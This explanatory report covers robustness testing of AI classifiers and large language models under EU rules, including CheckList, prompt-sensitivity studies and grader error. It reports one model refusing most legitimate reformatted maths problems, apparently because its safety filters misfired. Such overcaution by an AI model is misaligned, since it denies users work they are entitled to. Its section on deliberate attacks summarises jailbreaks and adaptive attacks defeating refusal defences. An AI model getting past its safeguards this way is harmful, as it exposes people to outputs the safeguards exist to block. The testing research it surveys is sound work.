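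Carmakers will deal with vehicle law, but the definition of a safety component still matters to them. Under the amended definition, an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist the user or add convenience don't qualify. The maker of the invented sign classifier could describe the display as a convenience, but it would be harder to say the same of a version that limits the car's speed to prevent crashes. The same network, with the same failure rate, could therefore have a safety function in one product but not in another. Because the definition depends on the provider's stated purpose, authorities should compare that purpose with the product's advertising.

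The amendments also let member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in the second group of sectors, to check it against the Act's requirements. The state must first adopt a framework with detailed rules and notify the Commission. These tests are field trials, so they are most useful for finding failures that nobody has listed.

### Fixed limits or justified ones?

The EU has so far let each provider choose a robustness threshold and justify it, rather than setting numerical limits in law.

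Fixed limits make products comparable and leave providers less room to choose a limit that suits them. Suppose two companies sell software that sorts job applications, and each tests whether a few typing errors change the decision. One tolerates changes in 1% of cases and the other in 5%. Without a legal limit, both can write a plausible justification, assess themselves and declare that they comply. A legal limit of 1% would exclude the weaker product, and an authority could check compliance without assessing the company's justification. Small companies would also not have to derive a threshold themselves.

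But a limit means little without a specified test. If each typing error independently has a 0.1% chance of changing the decision on an application, 20 errors have about a 2% chance of changing it. The same program would pass a 1% limit if the tester added one error to each application and fail if the tester added 20. Legislators could specify the number of errors and publish a test set, but companies could then tune their programs to it.

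A single limit would also be too strict for some products and too lenient for others. Supporting a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 failure-free cases. For a disease with 200 suitable patients a year, collecting them would take 15 years, and patients would meanwhile go without a device that might be better than their current care. The same limit was 50 times too lenient for the sign classifier in the roadworks example. People can also give a published number more weight than it deserves, as seems to have happened with SMIRK's 93% detection limit, which began as an illustration.

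The stronger case is for setting general testing rules across all sectors and numerical requirements for particular products. A standard for all sectors could require providers to set the threshold before the test, use an upper confidence bound and report the exact conditions, because these rules make sense whether a system assesses job applications or tumours. Product standards could then add numerical requirements where the tasks and operating environments are similar enough. The July amendments allow for this, since their recitals call on the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of sector laws. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

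Letting providers justify their own thresholds works best when someone independent reviews the justification. A notified body can ask a medical device maker why it chose a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and reject a poor answer. Fixed limits would be most useful for recruitment software, because nobody outside the company has to review the justification before the product goes on sale. But the standard for uses like recruitment is the least likely to contain fixed limits, because it has to cover every sector.

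## Does the approach work for large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text in response to a prompt, such as a question, a document or a set of instructions. The eight parts of a testable claim also apply to these models, but several are much harder to specify. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, attributes this to four properties of the models: open-ended outputs, several valid answers to the same input, high sensitivity to context, and variation between runs.

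Suppose a train company uses a language model to sort passengers' messages into refund requests, complaints and questions. The version in the claim has to include the company's instructions to the model and the model's settings, because changing either can change the answers.

The domain is harder to describe than for the invented sign classifier. The company can limit the language and length of the messages, but free text has no obvious equivalent of a minimum sign size. For example, "Thank you for two lovely hours on platform 4" is short, correctly spelled English, but it is probably a sarcastic complaint.

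A perturbation has to preserve the input's meaning, and the size of the change doesn't reliably show whether it does. Thin haze leaves an 80 sign readable as 80, but changing one letter turns "the refund has now arrived" into "the refund has not arrived". A complete rewrite can still mean the same as the original. Formal verification needs a precisely defined set of inputs, and "every message with the same meaning" is not precisely defined.

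Expected behaviour is easier to define for some tasks than for others. A message sorter has three possible answers, and staff will agree on the right one for most messages. If the model also writes the replies, two quite different replies can both be good, and staff may disagree about whether a third is good.

A language model may answer the same message differently from run to run, but testers can still get a fair estimate of its failure rate by drawing messages at random from actual use and running each one once. The share of wrong answers then averages over both messages and runs. The variation does distort tests that compare answers to two versions of a message. If a model gives one answer in 95% of runs and another in 5%, two runs on the identical message will differ 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. Testers who add a typo before the second run should therefore also measure how often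 the answer changes without the typo.

### The CheckList method

The text examples in ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods, such as typos and added web addresses, come from CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). The tester lists the capabilities that the task requires, such as coping with typos or understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each:

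- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. The tester can generate hundreds of them from a template, for example by varying the verb and the noun in "I didn't love the food".
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way, or at least not the other way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its tone more positive.

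Only the minimum functionality tests need labels. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on three commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add random web links or user names | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
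| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

A service that rated every text as neutral would pass all the invariance tests, as would the classifier that labels every image "dog". It would also pass the directional tests, since its rating would never move the wrong way. An assessor therefore can't skip the tests with known answers to reduce labelling.

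The failure rates apply to the constructed sentences, not to ordinary use. BERT, a research network, was right about 91.5% of film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the constructed tests with the negation at the end.

CheckList is good at finding faults. In a two-hour trial with 18 participants, those with the full set of tools found an average of 6.2 serious bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those with none. Passing its tests is less informative than failing them. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a service can pass simple fairness tests and still be unfair, and they exclude worst-case security problems from the method's scope.

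### Does it carry over to language models?

The same tests can be run on a language model because they require only its inputs and outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 rules about how an output should respond to a change in the input, and applies 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average, and the rate for individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%.

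When people checked more than 900 of these failures, only 62% were real faults. Sometimes the change had destroyed the meaning, as when a program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul". In other cases, the program that compared the answers marked equivalent ones as different, or the answers differed but were both correct. For instance, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. A threshold on the raw failure rate, which ISO/IEC's draft calls for, would count these false alarms against the model.

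The tests also miss faults. In about 27% of cases the model's original answer was wrong, but the model stayed consistent and passed.

Cho and colleagues repeated about 99,000 failed tests nine more times. Only 28% of the tests failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer. They concluded that variation between runs is not a major concern, but these figures are less reassuring. They also repeated only the failures, so it is unknown how many of the passing tests would have failed in other runs.

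### How much does the wording matter?

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded 1,640 factual questions and 1,141 maths problems and put them to 13 models, including GPT-4.1. They switched off random variation in the models' answers and used two automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings, and most of these differences cancelled out in the average.

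The 23% slightly overstates how often correctness changes. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's grade changed for 21.8%. It answered only 9.1% of the original questions correctly, and 6.8% by majority vote, so correctness could have changed for at most 15.9%. The other changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. Human checkers also rejected between 2% and 8% of a sample of the rewordings, so faulty rewordings could account for a few more of the changes.

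Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each type:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 |
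| Added text, such as an emotional phrase | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Rewording | 0.38 | 5.66 |

These are the worst results in each group, so the typical loss is smaller. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Even so, a single type of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results is due to the form of the prompt. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

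Var(*Y*) = Var(average of *Y* for each question) + average(Var of *Y* within each question).

Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, so each has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The first gets the same 80% of questions right in every version, so all its variance is between questions, while the second gets every question right in 80% of its versions, so all its variance is within questions. For the real models, the within-question variance was up to half of the total. This variance includes any variation between runs, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once.

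Some, but not all, later models are much steadier. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reformatted maths problems in 13 ways, and average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude refused most of the problems that involved manipulating symbols, possibly because its safety filters misclassified them as attacks. Anyone reporting a model's robustness therefore has to specify whether a refusal counts as a failure.

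Irrelevant text can be just as damaging, at least for small models. *DAGGER* (2026) added unnecessary details to maths problems in Bangla. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points, and one small non-reasoning model fell from 53.7% to 13.0%.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers grade the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt formats. With conventional automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model compared each answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

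This is convincing for average accuracy but less so for individual answers. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of the questions got the same grade in all 12 formats. A user who asks a question once could therefore get a wrong answer because of the format.

A model that grades answers also makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 98% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is θ, the measured accuracy is

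*p* = 0.98 θ + 0.20 (1 − θ).

A system that is right 99% of the time scores 97.2%, so its measured failure rate is almost three times the true rate. A system that is right 70% of the time scores 74.6%. If typos reduced accuracy from 99% to 70%, the measured drop would be 22.6 points instead of 29. The grader can also create a false drop, for example if it accepts a smaller share of correct answers when prompts contain typos.

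If people grade a sample of the answers, testers can estimate the two rates and solve the equation for θ:

θ = (*p* − 0.20) / 0.78.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction for this bias, with confidence intervals. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the grader's bias was substantial. However, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a correction can fail if the grader's accuracy differs between the models being compared. For a robustness test, it is safest to estimate the grader's accuracy separately for normal and perturbed prompts.

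Correction is also too imprecise for strict thresholds. If testers estimate the 98% from 1,000 correct answers, its standard error is about 0.44 percentage points. That error alone gives the corrected accuracy a standard error of about 0.56 points, more than five times a permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It would be better for people to check every answer the grader rejects and a random sample of those it accepts.

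Graders are themselves sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions to the graders and found low agreement between the resulting verdicts. The testing protocol should therefore include the exact grading prompt.

### Deliberate attacks

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get round the refusals. As with image classifiers, attackers can adapt to a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, some human and some automated, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

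Success rates also vary widely between attacks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one attack succeeded between 2% and 100% of the time across six mostly older models. On the model where it succeeded 2% of the time, a different attack succeeded 39% of the time. On another model, the first attack succeeded 44% of the time and the second 1%, so neither is a reliable test by itself.

A fixed set of attacks can support a claim only about those attacks. Evaluators can test whether at most 1% of these attempts succeed against this version of the model, but they can't conclude that attackers will succeed at most 1% of the time, because the next attacker can try a different attack.

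A robustness claim also needs to state a limit on the attacker's effort. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. Users would benefit more from knowing how many attempts, or how many hours of skilled work, testers needed for their first success.

Assessments should report resistance to attack alongside performance on legitimate requests, because a model that refuses everything resists every attack. If safety filters caused Claude's refusals on the reformatted maths problems, testing only its resistance to attack would not have revealed that the filters also reduced its performance on legitimate requests.

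### One task or every task?

People who think it is possible to assess a narrow claim can point to tasks like the train company's message sorting. The company can draw messages from its own records, have staff label them, and set a limit on wrong answers, such as 2%. Under the earlier sample-size rule, that limit would be supported at 95% confidence if the model sorted 149 independent messages without a mistake.

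The clearest evidence that the approach works for large language models comes from tasks where a computer can work out the right answer. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what 684 programs would do, first on their original inputs and then on ten changed inputs each. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right about 99% of the time on the original inputs. On the changed inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 20 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall. The assessment therefore distinguished two models that had performed about equally well on the original inputs.

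Medical advice is a harder case. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 6,232 patient descriptions. The models had to decide whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The researchers changed the patient's gender or made the tone more emotional or uncertain, and doctors judged many of the same descriptions. GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view on 91.7% of decisions for unaltered descriptions, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the tone was more emotional.

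To check that the changes had not altered the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues looked separately at cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same. GPT-4o's score still fell by 3.6 points on average over all the changes, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. The doctors' score rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the researchers selected the cases by the doctors' own answers.

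This shows that assessors can measure robustness even when the right answer is a matter of judgement, but only with limited precision. Individual doctors agreed with the majority view on only 90.5% of decisions, so assessors could not use such labels to check a limit of 1 failure in 1,000.

The argument against making robustness claims about a general-purpose model is that the model has no defined domain or operational profile. Without these, an assessor cannot decide how much weight to give each result, or estimate a failure rate for uses that nobody has listed. In the *Brittlebench* results, Claude Opus 4.5 lost less accuracy than GPT-5 from typos but more from extra characters around the prompt, so which model is more robust depends on what users type.

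For creative tasks, researchers must also decide what counts as failure. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent an alien creature and scores its novelty on a ten-point scale. Under a rule fixed in advance, a pair of prompts is stable if their scores differ by at most one point on average. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and 7.97 with one of the rewordings. Each average comes from only about ten answers, so the difference may be partly due to chance. It is also unclear whether the rewordings set the same task, since one specifies that the creature "evolved" on its planet.

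Good results on even a large collection of benchmarks support claims only about the tasks and changes in the collection, not about general use. The collection is still useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, and a bad result can refute a general claim of robustness.

The view that only narrow claims can be assessed is therefore stronger, and it means that whoever deploys the model has to do much of the assessment. The train company can't rely on the model maker's benchmark results for its own messages, and has to test again whenever the model or the instructions change. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten rules specific to the system and tracking how often the model breaks them. A sudden rise after an update would be a reason to label a new sample of messages, even though many of the failures would be false alarms.
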